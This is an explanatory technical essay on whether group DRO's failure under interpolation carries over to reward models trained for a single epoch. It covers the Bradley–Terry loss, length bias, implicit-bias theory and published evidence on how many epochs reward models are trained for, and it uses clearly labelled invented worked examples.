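# Does Group DRO Fail in Single-Epoch Reward Model Training as It Does in Networks Trained to Zero Loss?

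## Group DRO, reward models and the question

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a machine-learning model to do as well as possible on whichever group of examples it handles worst. Ordinary training aims at the average over all examples, so a model can do well on average while failing on some identifiable part of the data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) reported in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that group DRO fails when a large neural network fits its training data perfectly, but works when strong regularization keeps the network from fitting so closely.

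Group DRO could be useful for training reward models. A reward model is a language model that outputs a single score for how good a response to a prompt is. Developers train it on comparisons between responses, then use its scores to train a chatbot further, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward models are very large, but developers usually train them for only about one pass over the data, so they may never reach the perfect fit behind the 2019 result.

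### How a reward model is trained

The training data are preference pairs, each with a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The preferences can come from sources other than paid annotators. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies three datasets. One has human labels, one uses upvotes on StackExchange answers, and one consists of responses that a language model wrote under prompts for better and worse output. Reasonable people can disagree about which response is better, so the labels are not ground truth.

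The model is typically a pretrained transformer, the standard architecture of language models, with an added output layer that produces one number, r(x, y). According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually read that number off at the last token of the response. To turn two scores into a probability they use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons:

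P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = exp(r(x, y⁺)) / [exp(r(x, y⁺)) + exp(r(x, y⁻))] = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The difference r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) is the margin of the pair, and the Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences, so adding 10 to the scores of both responses doesn't change the loss.

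At a margin of 0, the model scores the two responses equally and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, and it approaches zero as the margin grows without reaching it. A pair with a margin of −1, which the model ranks the wrong way round, has a loss of 1.31. Ranking a pair correctly is much easier than fitting it closely. A margin of 0.1 counts as a correct ranking, but its loss is 0.64, only slightly lower than at a margin of 0.

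### Length as a shortcut

Annotators often prefer the longer of two responses. Singhal and colleagues found that always picking the longer one matches the recorded preference in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs on their three datasets. A reward model trained on such data can lower its average loss by scoring longer text higher. It then does well on pairs whose preferred response is longer and badly on the rest.

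Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, measured accuracy separately on pairs where the preferred response is longer and pairs where it is shorter. They trained ordinary reward models for one epoch (one pass) on 30,000 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset in which the preferred response is the longer one 58% of the time. Their model built on Qwen2.5-7B correctly ranked 80.72% of the longer-preferred test pairs but only 56.88% of the shorter-preferred ones. With Gemma2-9B the figures were 80.86% and 47.63%, the second of which is worse than chance. The overall accuracies, 70.14% and 66.42%, hide most of this gap. All of these figures are for test data, so they don't show how well the models ranked the shorter-preferred pairs they had trained on.

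Some of the errors are also large. Singhal and colleagues followed individual training pairs over several epochs and found that in the overwhelming majority of confident wrong rankings, the model had ranked the longer response higher. A pair with a margin of −3 has a loss of 3.05, so even a modest number of confident errors can raise the average loss of shorter-preferred pairs.

A longer answer may be longer because it contains more, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that features like length are partly informative about quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) likewise treats a simple spurious correlation as a poor explanation of length bias, and aims for length to make no difference when the correctness of the answer is held fixed. The information that length carries about quality is less of a problem for group DRO than for methods that remove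 length from the reward, because group DRO only requires the reward model to rank pairs tolerably well in each group. The model can still use length where that helps.

### Groups and the two objectives

A group is a set of training examples that the developer defines in advance. Sagawa and colleagues defined groups by combining the label with an attribute correlated with it. Their bird photographs formed four groups, the smallest of which was waterbirds on a land background. The natural counterpart for preference pairs is to group them by whether the preferred response is longer or shorter than the other.

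On that division alone, the disadvantaged group is not small. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) examines a pool of about 155,000 human preference pairs, and the preferred response is the shorter one in 40.3% of them. Small groups appear when the developer also divides the pairs by a second attribute, such as the type of prompt. The example from here on is an invented training run of this kind, with 80,000 preference pairs in four groups. The losses in the table are also invented and describe the model at some point during training.

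| Group | Pairs | Share | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, longer response preferred | 46,400 | 58% | 0.45 |
| Chat, shorter response preferred | 31,200 | 39% | 0.62 |
| Coding, longer response preferred | 1,600 | 2% | 0.50 |
| Coding, shorter response preferred | 800 | 1% | 0.90 |

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes the average loss over all training examples. Write θ for the parameters of the model, L_g(θ) for the average loss in group g and p_g for the share of the data in that group. ERM then solves

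minimize over θ: Σ_g p_g L_g(θ)

Each group counts in proportion to its size, and its size may be an accident of how someone collected the data, as *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) notes about medical records. Group DRO drops the shares and looks only at the group with the highest expected loss:

minimize over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

With the losses in the table, the ERM objective is 0.52 and the group DRO objective is 0.90. Suppose the loss on the 800 short-answer coding pairs falls to 0.60 and nothing else changes. The ERM objective falls by 0.003, which is hard to distinguish from training noise. The group DRO objective falls from 0.90 to 0.62, which is the loss on the short-answer chat pairs, now the worst group.

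The same objective also protects against a change in the mix of groups between training and use, which is why it is called "distributionally robust". If an adversary could choose any group proportions, the expected loss would be a weighted average of the group losses, and the adversary would maximize it by putting all the weight on the worst group. Minimizing the worst group's loss is therefore equivalent to minimizing the highest expected loss over all possible mixtures.

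In principle, L_g is the expected loss on new examples from the group, but a developer can only estimate it by averaging the loss over the group's training examples. For the coding group with shorter preferred responses, the developer must estimate the loss on all such comparisons from 800 pairs.

Researchers judge the result by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group. For a reward model, accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. When pairs are grouped by length, worst-group accuracy is 56.88% and 47.63% for the two models of Zhao and colleagues. Training minimizes a loss, while the evaluation counts correct rankings. The group with the highest loss may not have the lowest accuracy, because a few pairs that the model confidently ranks wrong can raise a group's loss above that of a group with more errors.

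### The online algorithm

Computing the exact maximum would require a pass over the whole dataset before every model update. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight q_g for each group, with the weights summing to 1, and adjust the weights and the model together as examples come in. Each of the m groups starts with weight 1/m. Each update then goes as follows.

1. Draw a group g uniformly, so that each group has a chance of 1/m whatever its size.
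2. Draw one example from that group and compute its loss under the current model.
3. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q × loss), where η_q is a step size that sets how fast the weights move.
4. Divide all the weights by their new sum, so that they again add up to 1.
5. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by q_g: θ ← θ − η_θ × q_g × ∇loss, where η_θ is the usual learning rate.

Because every group is drawn equally often, the scaled gradient steps follow, on average, the gradient of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ), a weighted loss whose weights shift towards the groups with high losses.

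In one update of the running example, all four weights start at 0.25 and η_q = 0.1. The sampled pair comes from the coding group with shorter preferred responses, and the model gives it a margin of −1, so the loss is 1.31. The group's weight is multiplied by exp(0.1 × 1.31) = 1.140, which raises it to 0.285. The weights now sum to 1.035, and dividing by that sum gives this group 0.275 and each of the others 0.242. The model then takes its gradient step on this pair at 0.275 times the learning rate.

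A single update changes the group weights little. If the draw had been a chat pair with a margin of 3 and a loss of 0.05, its group's weight would have gone from 0.250 to 0.251. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the margin is about 15 times larger for the wrongly ranked coding pair than for this chat pair, but this is also true under ERM. Group DRO's added effect builds up over time because each update multiplies a weight that already includes all the earlier multipliers. If the group losses stayed at the values in the table for 100 draws from each group, the coding group with shorter preferred responses would have 92% of the total weight and the largest chat group 1%. In a real run, the losses change as the model learns, and the weights follow with a delay. Once every loss is close to zero, the multipliers are all close to 1 and the weights hardly change.

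Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, contrast this with the cruder procedure of training at each step only on the group with the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of that sort unstable in some settings. They prove that their own algorithm converges when the loss is convex, but a neural network's loss is not convex. In practice, they process examples in small batches and add momentum to the gradient steps, and the procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of epochs.

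A simpler remedy would be to fix the weights in advance, for instance by sampling every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues tried this, and on two image datasets it came close to group DRO. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, against 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO. The fixed weights apparently overemphasized the rare group. Group DRO adjusts its weights in response to the losses, so it can lower a group's weight once the model handles that group well.

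### One epoch

An epoch is one pass over the training data. In the running example, the developer trains in batches of 64 pairs, so an epoch takes 80,000 / 64 = 1,250 steps, and under ERM the model trains on each pair exactly once. Under group DRO, the developer would also call 1,250 steps one epoch. But the algorithm picks groups without regard to their size, so one epoch is the same amount of training without necessarily using each pair exactly once.

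A model is overparameterized if it has enough parameters to fit every training example. A network with 7 billion parameters has almost 90,000 for each of the 80,000 pairs, so it is almost certainly overparameterized. A model interpolates when it has fitted its whole training set, with a loss close to zero. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, this requires ranking every training pair correctly and by a large margin. If every pair had a margin of 0.5, training accuracy would be 100% but the loss would still be 0.47. Unlike overparameterization, interpolation depends on how long training goes on as well as on the model's size relative to its data.

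Most earlier work on distributionally robust training dealt with models that cannot bring their training loss close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues instead trained overparameterized networks until they fitted practically every example, which took between 20 and 300 epochs depending on the dataset. They found that group DRO failed at that point, when the training loss was near zero in every group. A reward model also has the capacity to reach near-zero training loss. The question is whether group DRO still fails if training stops after one pass over the data.

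## What the collapse is and what it requires

Interpolation collapse occurs when group DRO's advantage over ERM disappears because both methods bring the training loss close to zero in every group. At that point the two objectives hardly differ. If ERM has brought the loss of each of the four groups in the running example below 0.001, group DRO can lower the highest group loss by less than 0.001.

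A low average loss isn't enough for this. The coding pairs with shorter preferred responses make up 1% of the data, so the average training loss can be 0.001 when the loss is 0.1 in that group and zero everywhere else. The smaller the smallest group, the closer the average must be to zero to guarantee that the worst group's loss is also small.

### Three causes of low worst-group accuracy

Interpolation collapse is one of three common reasons a model does badly on new examples from a small group. The other two are ordinary reliance on a shortcut and minority overfitting.

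When a model relies on a shortcut such as length, its loss stays high on the training pairs that the shortcut gets wrong, so the problem is visible in the training data as well as the test data. In an extreme case, Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on bird photographs with ERM for a single epoch, and it classified only 7.1% of its worst training group correctly. Group DRO can help here because it gives more weight to groups with high training loss.

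Under interpolation collapse, the model fits the small group's training examples as closely as those of other groups, but the fit doesn't carry over to new examples from the small group. That group therefore has a large generalization gap (its loss on new examples minus its loss on training examples). Group DRO sets group weights from training losses alone, so the gap doesn't affect them.

Minority overfitting is a fall in worst-group test accuracy that comes from repeating or heavily weighting the few examples of a small group. It can happen while the loss in the larger groups is still well above zero, so it doesn't require the model to fit its whole training set. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues observed such a fall in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) when they sampled small classes more often. Delzer and Bender point out that a network can easily overfit a minority group's few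 training examples, which then don't stop it from learning the shortcut.

To tell the three cases apart, a developer needs each group's training and test results under both ERM and group DRO, because test accuracy alone can look the same in all three.

### Training to convergence

Sagawa and colleagues compared the two methods on three datasets. Their Waterbirds dataset has 4,795 training photographs of birds, 56 of which show a waterbird on a land background. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The network has to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men. MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences. Its six groups combine the three possible answers with whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never", and the smallest has 1,521 pairs.

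They used ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, for the photographs and BERT, an early transformer, for the sentence pairs. All the networks started from pretrained parameters. The table gives their accuracy on the worst group at the end of training.

| Dataset | Epochs | Training, ERM | Training, group DRO | Test, ERM | Test, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 300 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
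| CelebA | 50 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 20 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |

The collapse is clearest on CelebA. Under ERM, worst-group accuracy fell from 99.9% on the training images to 41.1% on the test images, while average accuracy fell only from 100.0% to 94.8%. Group DRO also scored 41.1% on the worst group in the test set, which is 74 of 180 photographs of blond men, so both networks classified the same number correctly. On MultiNLI, group DRO's lead over ERM is 0.7 percentage points, less than half the standard error of 1.6 points that Sagawa and colleagues give for a similar accuracy.

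These networks fit their training data despite ordinary regularization, meaning measures that limit how closely a model fits that data. The ResNet50 runs used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, and the usual ℓ2 penalty on the size of the parameters. The BERT runs used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Training on MultiNLI lasted 20 epochs, whereas developers usually fine-tune pretrained language models for a small fixed number of epochs because average test accuracy soon stops rising.

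The Waterbirds result doesn't fit this account. Both networks classify every training image correctly, yet group DRO does 16.9 points better than ERM on the worst test group. Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO didn't improve worst-group test accuracy, which is true of CelebA and MultiNLI but not Waterbirds. The choice of test images can't explain the difference, because each of the two waterbird groups in the test set has 642 images, which puts the standard error of an accuracy in this range at just under 2 points. Chance variation between training runs could explain part of it, but the published table doesn't report this variation.

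The Waterbirds result is still consistent with how the two objectives are defined. If ERM has brought every group's loss close to zero, its network is also nearly optimal for group DRO. But a large network can fit the same training data in many ways that can give different answers on new examples. The heavier weight on small groups early in training may have led the group DRO network to a fit that generalizes better. So near-zero training loss removes the reason to expect an advantage from group DRO, but it doesn't rule one out. For the advantage to disappear reliably, the two methods must also arrive at the same kind of fit.

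### Why group weights lose their influence

For a pair with a large margin m, the Bradley–Terry loss is close to a simple exponential:

log(1 + e^(−m)) ≈ e^(−m)

Multiplying this loss by a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect on the loss as lowering the margin by ln 10, or about 2.3. At a margin of 100, this changes little, because the weighted pair has the same loss as an unweighted pair with a margin of 97.7. At a margin of 1, the exponential approximation is poor and the weight matters much more. It raises the loss from 0.31 to 3.13, the loss of an unweighted pair with a margin of −3.1, so a pair the model ranks correctly affects training much like a confident error.

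The effect of the shift depends on its size relative to the margins. In a linear reward model, where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, doubling every parameter doubles every margin and leaves all rankings unchanged. Only the relative sizes of the parameters affect how the model ranks new pairs.

An invented example with two features shows the consequence. Training pair A has weight 10, and its preferred response is 1 higher than the rejected one in the first feature and equal in the second. Training pair B has weight 1, and its preferred response is 1 higher in the second feature and equal in the first. Pair C isn't in the training data. Its preferred response is 1 higher in the first feature and 2 lower in the second, so its margin is the margin of A minus twice the margin of B. If both parameters start at zero and training follows the gradient in very small steps, the margin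 m of each training pair satisfies m + e^m = 1 + w × t, where w is the pair's weight and t is the learning rate times the number of steps.

| Training time t | Margin of A (weight 10) | Margin of B (weight 1) | A divided by B | Margin of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.18 | 0.44 | 4.9 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 4.57 | 2.18 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 6.90 | 4.57 | 1.5 | −2.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.12 | 13.82 | 1.2 | −11.51 |

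With equal weights, A and B would always have the same margin, and the model would rank C wrongly from the start. The weight of 10 makes the model rank C correctly at first, but the ranking flips at a time of about 12. The training pairs stay correctly ranked, and their margins keep growing. The difference between those margins settles at 2.3, so it becomes a smaller and smaller part of the total. The weight still keeps C correctly ranked when the loss of pair B is 0.11, but no longer does by the time that loss has fallen to 0.01.

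The weights in group DRO can be much larger than 10. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) defines the weight of a single example as the weight of its group divided by the number of examples in the group. In the running example, equal group weights would make each of the 800 coding pairs with shorter preferred responses count 58 times as much as each of the 46,400 chat pairs with longer ones, which corresponds to a margin shift of 4.1. After 100 draws from each group at constant losses, the group weights raise the ratio to about 5,200 and the shift to 8.6. An unweighted pair with a margin of 8.6 has a loss of only about 0.0002, so in a linear model, weights this uneven still matter at training losses that most developers would call zero.

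### Proofs for linear models

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that as training continues, a linear model's parameters grow without limit but their direction converges to the maximum-margin solution. This is the direction that makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible for parameters of a given length. The theorem assumes that some parameter vector classifies every training example correctly, that the loss is smooth and decreases with an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does, and that training is gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size.

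The theorem covers a linear reward model directly, because training one amounts to logistic regression without a constant term.

The proof depends on the exponential tail. The gradient from an example with margin m shrinks roughly as e^(−m), so as all margins grow, the examples with the smallest margins supply almost the whole gradient. These examples, called support vectors, determine the direction in which the parameters grow. The starting point of training becomes irrelevant because its contribution stays fixed while the parameters keep growing. Byrd and Lipton (2018) point out in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that the maximum-margin solution depends only on where the training examples lie, so giving an example ten times the weight doesn't change it.

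Training converges to this solution very slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but for almost all datasets the distance from the limiting direction falls only as 1/log t. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The training loss can therefore be tiny long before the weights lose their influence.

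Zhai and colleagues credit Xu, Ye and Ruan's *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) with proving that a linear classifier converges to the same maximum-margin solution with fixed example weights as without them. The proof doesn't cover group DRO, which changes its weights during training. Zhai and colleagues therefore studied what they call generalized reweighting, a class of methods that minimize a weighted average of the example losses and may change the weights at every step. The class includes ERM, fixed weights and group DRO.

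For the logistic loss, their theorem covers linear models with more features than training examples, where no example's feature vector is a linear combination of the others. If the training loss goes to zero, the direction of the parameters converges, and every example's weight stays above some positive level, then that direction is the maximum-margin solution. The loss is guaranteed to go to zero and the direction to converge if the example weights converge to positive values and the learning rate is small enough. A method that trained only on the current worst group would give the other groups zero weight much of the time, so the theorem would not cover it.

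Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for the squared loss, with simpler reasoning. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training examples' feature vectors to the parameters, and the weights on the examples can change only which combination is added. Only one point reachable through such steps fits all the examples exactly. ERM and group DRO therefore end at the same point if they start at the same point and both reach zero loss. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this by training a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. The parameters converged to the same values under ERM, fixed weights and group DRO, and the group weights in group DRO also converged, as the theorem assumes.

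### Evidence from deep networks

The proofs don't cover the networks in which the collapse first appeared. Zhai and colleagues extend the squared-loss result to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. They explain that this extension fails for the logistic loss without a penalty on the parameters, because the parameters grow without limit and the network stops behaving like its linear approximation. *Position* (2026) mentions an extension of the maximum-margin result to homogeneous deep networks, where multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant, but transformers don't have this property. Soudry and colleagues also note that Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, changes the solution to which training converges.

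For deep networks, the evidence that weights lose their influence comes from experiments. Byrd and Lipton trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other and trained for 1,000 epochs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network answered "dog", but by the end this effect had disappeared. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a given test image, where each model's answer was a majority vote over nine runs. Nine runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The result also held with Adam and when the researchers flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. With flipped labels, no rule based on the true classes fits the training data perfectly, but the network could still fit every example.

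Byrd and Lipton repeated the test with BERT on a dataset of possible paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, the share of test pairs that the model classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to stabilize, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for 3 or 4. In all their experiments, the effect of the weights began to fade only long after training accuracy had reached 100%. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the image and toy-data experiments and also found a strong early effect that later fades.

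These experiments used fixed class weights rather than group DRO, and they measured how often a model chose each class rather than its accuracy on small groups. They support the explanation of the collapse but don't show how long the collapse takes in other settings. Sagawa and colleagues found no significant advantage for group DRO after 20 epochs of BERT training, far fewer than Byrd and Lipton's 100 epochs, but they used a different dataset, optimizer and weights.

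One exception in these experiments may help explain the Waterbirds result. When Byrd and Lipton used a residual network, the weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs, but the effect vanished when they removed batch normalization. Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet50, which is also a residual network, and kept batch normalization, so it may have preserved some influence of the group weights. This can't be the full explanation, because the CelebA runs used the same network and showed no advantage.

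None of the limit theorems applies to training that stops after a limited number of steps. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes findings that weights then still affect how well a model generalizes, through both the margin and the balance between the training and target distributions. Zhai and colleagues list training without early stopping among their main assumptions, but they caution that robust training methods have failed to improve significantly on ERM on several real-world benchmarks even with early stopping. Avoiding the collapse therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage.

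### Losses that preserve the effect of weights

The effect of the weights fades because multiplying an exponential loss by a weight only shifts the margin by a fixed amount. Zhai and colleagues describe a proposal by other researchers to replace the exponential tail with a polynomial one, so that the loss at a large margin m falls roughly as 1/m^α for some positive α. Under this loss, the maximum-margin theorem no longer holds, and the limiting solution of a linear classifier depends on the weights.

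In the two-feature example, if the loss had a tail of 1/m, the ratio of A's margin to B's would tend to the cube root of 10, or about 2.15. C's margin is positive whenever this ratio is above 2, so the model would keep ranking C correctly however long training lasted. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the ratio tends to 1.

Another approach changes the margin inside the loss. Zhai and colleagues discuss the VS-loss, which can add a constant to the model's output and multiply it by a factor, with different values for different groups. Only the factor affects the limiting solution. The constant has a temporary effect, as does a weight, which amounts to a constant shift when margins are large. For preference pairs, a developer could halve the margin of every pair in a small group before computing the loss. A pair in that group would then need a margin of 10 to reach the same loss as another pair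 with a margin of 5, no matter how long training ran.

Both methods change the fit that training approaches in the limit, so the collapse depends on the loss function as well as on the size of the network. The new limit may not be better for the small group, and the proof for the polynomial tail covers only linear classifiers.

### Model size and pretraining

Most experiments on model size train each model until it stops learning, so they vary both a network's capacity to fit its training data and how closely it fits that data.

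Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They used a fixed reweighting that gives every group the same total weight, rather than group DRO. On CelebA, they varied the width of a small image network from 1 to 96. The narrowest network's worst-group accuracy was 87.6% on the training data and 74.4% on the test data. As the width grew, training accuracy rose to 100% and worst-group test accuracy fell below 40%, while average test accuracy improved.

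One experiment on Waterbirds used logistic regression on random combinations of features from a fixed pretrained network, with the number of combinations ranging from 1 to 10,000. With reweighting, the best worst-group test accuracy was 73.4%, reached with 90 combinations and a worst-group training accuracy of 82.3%. No model that fitted the whole training set did better than 57.6%. ERM gave poor worst-group accuracy at every size. Reweighting therefore helped the small models but lost much of its benefit in the large ones, the same pattern as the collapse of group DRO. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also describes this as a result about reweighted training, and examines ERM separately.

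Sagawa and colleagues attribute the result to how many examples a model has to memorize. A small model can't fit the heavily weighted minority examples while relying on the shortcut, so it has to learn the feature that works in all groups. A large model can use the shortcut for the majority and memorize the exceptions. Their simulations support this explanation. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them in groups where the shortcut works, worst-group test accuracy was 71.5% for the best small model and around 45% for very large ones. When the majority made up 50% of the data, or when the shortcut was much less informative than the real feature, large models did better than small ones. Replacing the shortcut with noise also eliminated the harm from larger model size.

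The simulations have mixed implications for length bias. In the running example, the longer response is preferred in 60% of pairs, so a model that relied on length would still have to memorize 32,000 exceptions. This is much closer to the balanced simulation than to the one with a 90% majority, which should make a model less likely to rely on length. But length is easy for a model to measure and quality is hard, and large models did worse under that condition. The simulations don't show which effect is stronger in real preference data.

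In pretrained image networks and BERT, by contrast, Pham and colleagues found in 2021 that larger models did no worse on the worst group, according to LaBonte and colleagues. Pham and colleagues did not correct for unequal class sizes. LaBonte and colleagues added this correction when they repeated the comparison for one of the image families. With the correction, the benefit of larger models became much clearer on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the correction raised accuracy at every size but did not change the trend.

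LaBonte and colleagues also fine-tuned newer image networks and BERT models in sizes from 3.4 million to about 100 million parameters. With a suitable class-balancing method, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy. The improvement was up to 12% among models that had reached 100% training accuracy and up to 40% among those that hadn't. On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept rising with size well past the point where the models fitted every training example. On CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, it fell slightly after that point. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, increasing model size either made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy.

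These results weaken the claim that large models are bad for small groups in general. A better explanation is that pretrained networks already have useful features, so they need to memorize less. But Sagawa and colleagues also used pretrained features in their 2020 Waterbirds experiment and still found harm, so pretraining alone doesn't prevent the problem. LaBonte and colleagues studied how well large models generalize to small groups, but they balanced classes rather than groups and didn't test group DRO, so it remains unclear whether group DRO keeps its advantage as models grow.

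How to interpret the MultiNLI results also depends on what counts as fitting the data. LaBonte and colleagues say that BERT never interpolates MultiNLI, and they credit this for much of its robustness at larger sizes. But they define interpolation as exactly 100% training accuracy, and their largest BERT model had a training loss of roughly 0.01. In the earlier experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO had lost its advantage on MultiNLI at a worst-group training accuracy of 99.0%, so the collapse can happen without a perfect fit.

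### The conditions for the collapse

For group DRO to lose its advantage reliably and leave the worst group with poor test accuracy, all of the following must hold.

1. The model has enough capacity to fit every group at once. If it doesn't, lowering the loss in one group raises it in another, and the group weights affect the compromise.
2. The training data allow a near-perfect fit. If the same preference pair appears with opposite labels, for instance, no reward model can give both copies a loss below log 2.
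3. Training continues until the loss is close to zero in every group, under ERM as well as group DRO, and no regularization is strong enough to prevent this. Ranking every training pair correctly isn't sufficient.
4. The loss function is one under which weights lose their influence. The Bradley–Terry loss is of this kind because of its exponential tail.
5. The weights of individual examples stay above zero, and the margins become large compared with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. Waterbirds may be a case where training ended before this point.
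6. The resulting fit generalizes badly to at least one group. Otherwise ERM and group DRO perform equally well, and there is little for group DRO to improve.

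## How closely a reward model fits its data in one epoch

Developers settled on one epoch because further passes made their reward models worse at judging new comparisons. Most published evidence concerns validation results, which are measured on pairs the developer keeps out of training. We therefore have to rely partly on calculation to determine how closely a model fits its training pairs after one epoch.

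### Why one epoch became the norm

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an early and influential recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on InstructGPT, a series of OpenAI models that follow instructions. They trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters for a single epoch, lowering the learning rate from 0.000009 to a tenth of that by the end. The data covered about 33,000 prompts and each batch held 64 of them, so the run took roughly 520 steps. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave up to 2,304 comparisons per batch.

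Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but training for multiple epochs quickly overfitted the model and clearly worsened its validation loss. Even a single epoch caused overfitting when several comparisons that shared a response were spread across different batches.

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes a more severe problem. Cohere found that its reward models memorized heavily and that a second epoch over the same data led to a "catastrophic collapse in performance". Cohere therefore trained them in two stages on different data, first for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality pairs and then on about 350,000 high-quality ones.

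More recent papers also report the best results after one epoch. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model with 72 billion parameters did better with one epoch than with longer schedules. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained models with about 1 billion parameters for three epochs on two human preference datasets. Validation accuracy was highest after the first epoch, at 65% on one dataset and 72% on the other.

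One epoch can involve as much training as many epochs on a smaller dataset. Cohere's first stage processed about 4 million pairs, each of them once. The BERT networks of Sagawa and colleagues processed about 4.1 million examples in total over 20 passes through their MultiNLI training data. The batch sizes and models differed, so these counts only roughly compare the amount of training.

### Evidence for longer training

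In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) challenge the norm of training reward models for one epoch. They trained 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs, using three learning rates and several pretrained models as starting points. They trained on 270,000 pairs labeled by OpenAI's GPT-4o, 80,000 pairs curated from existing datasets, or both. They listed the best model for each of 18 combinations of starting point and training data, and eight of these models had trained for two epochs.

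This shows that a second epoch doesn't always do serious harm, but not that two epochs are better than one. Each entry in the list is the winner among runs that also differed in learning rate and random seed, and a small difference in benchmark score could decide which run won. Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, and found that training a reward model for more than one epoch didn't inherently make the chatbot worse.

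Singhal and colleagues usually trained for one or two epochs, until accuracy on held-out pairs no longer rose. For one analysis they trained for five epochs and saw no significant fall in that accuracy. This need not contradict the InstructGPT result, because Ouyang and colleagues were describing validation loss, which can get much worse while accuracy stays the same.

Suppose a model ranks 70% of validation pairs correctly and every margin is either 1 or −1. Its average loss is 0.61. If further training triples every margin, the model becomes more confident but its rankings don't change. Accuracy stays at 70%, while the loss rises to 0.95. A model that gives both responses in every pair the same score has a lower loss, 0.69.

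Ouyang and colleagues accepted this kind of overfitting in the same project when they trained the language model on example answers for 16 epochs. Validation loss worsened after one epoch, but human ratings improved with more. Stopping a reward model after one epoch is therefore partly a choice of which measure to prioritize.

A developer with more comparisons also gains little from reusing old ones. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that doubling the training data raised a reward model's validation accuracy by about 1.1%. If 40,000 new pairs add so little, a second pass over 40,000 old ones is unlikely to add much more.

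### Label noise and the loss floor

Disagreement between labelers limits how low the loss can go unless the model memorizes individual labels. The labelers for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A simple model of their disagreement gives an estimate of the limit.

Assume that every pair has a majority view, that each labeler reports it with the same probability q, and that labelers make their choices independently. Two labelers agree if both report the majority view or both report the opposite:

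q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73

The solution above one half is q ≈ 0.84. The best a reward model can do on new labels is to give the majority view a probability of 0.84. Its expected loss is then

−0.84 × log 0.84 − 0.16 × log 0.16 ≈ 0.44

This is the loss floor in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The model reaches it when it scores the majority's choice 1.66 higher than the other response in every pair. Its loss is then 0.17 on pairs whose label matches the majority view and 1.83 on the rest. Larger margins would lower the first figure but raise the second enough to increase the average loss.

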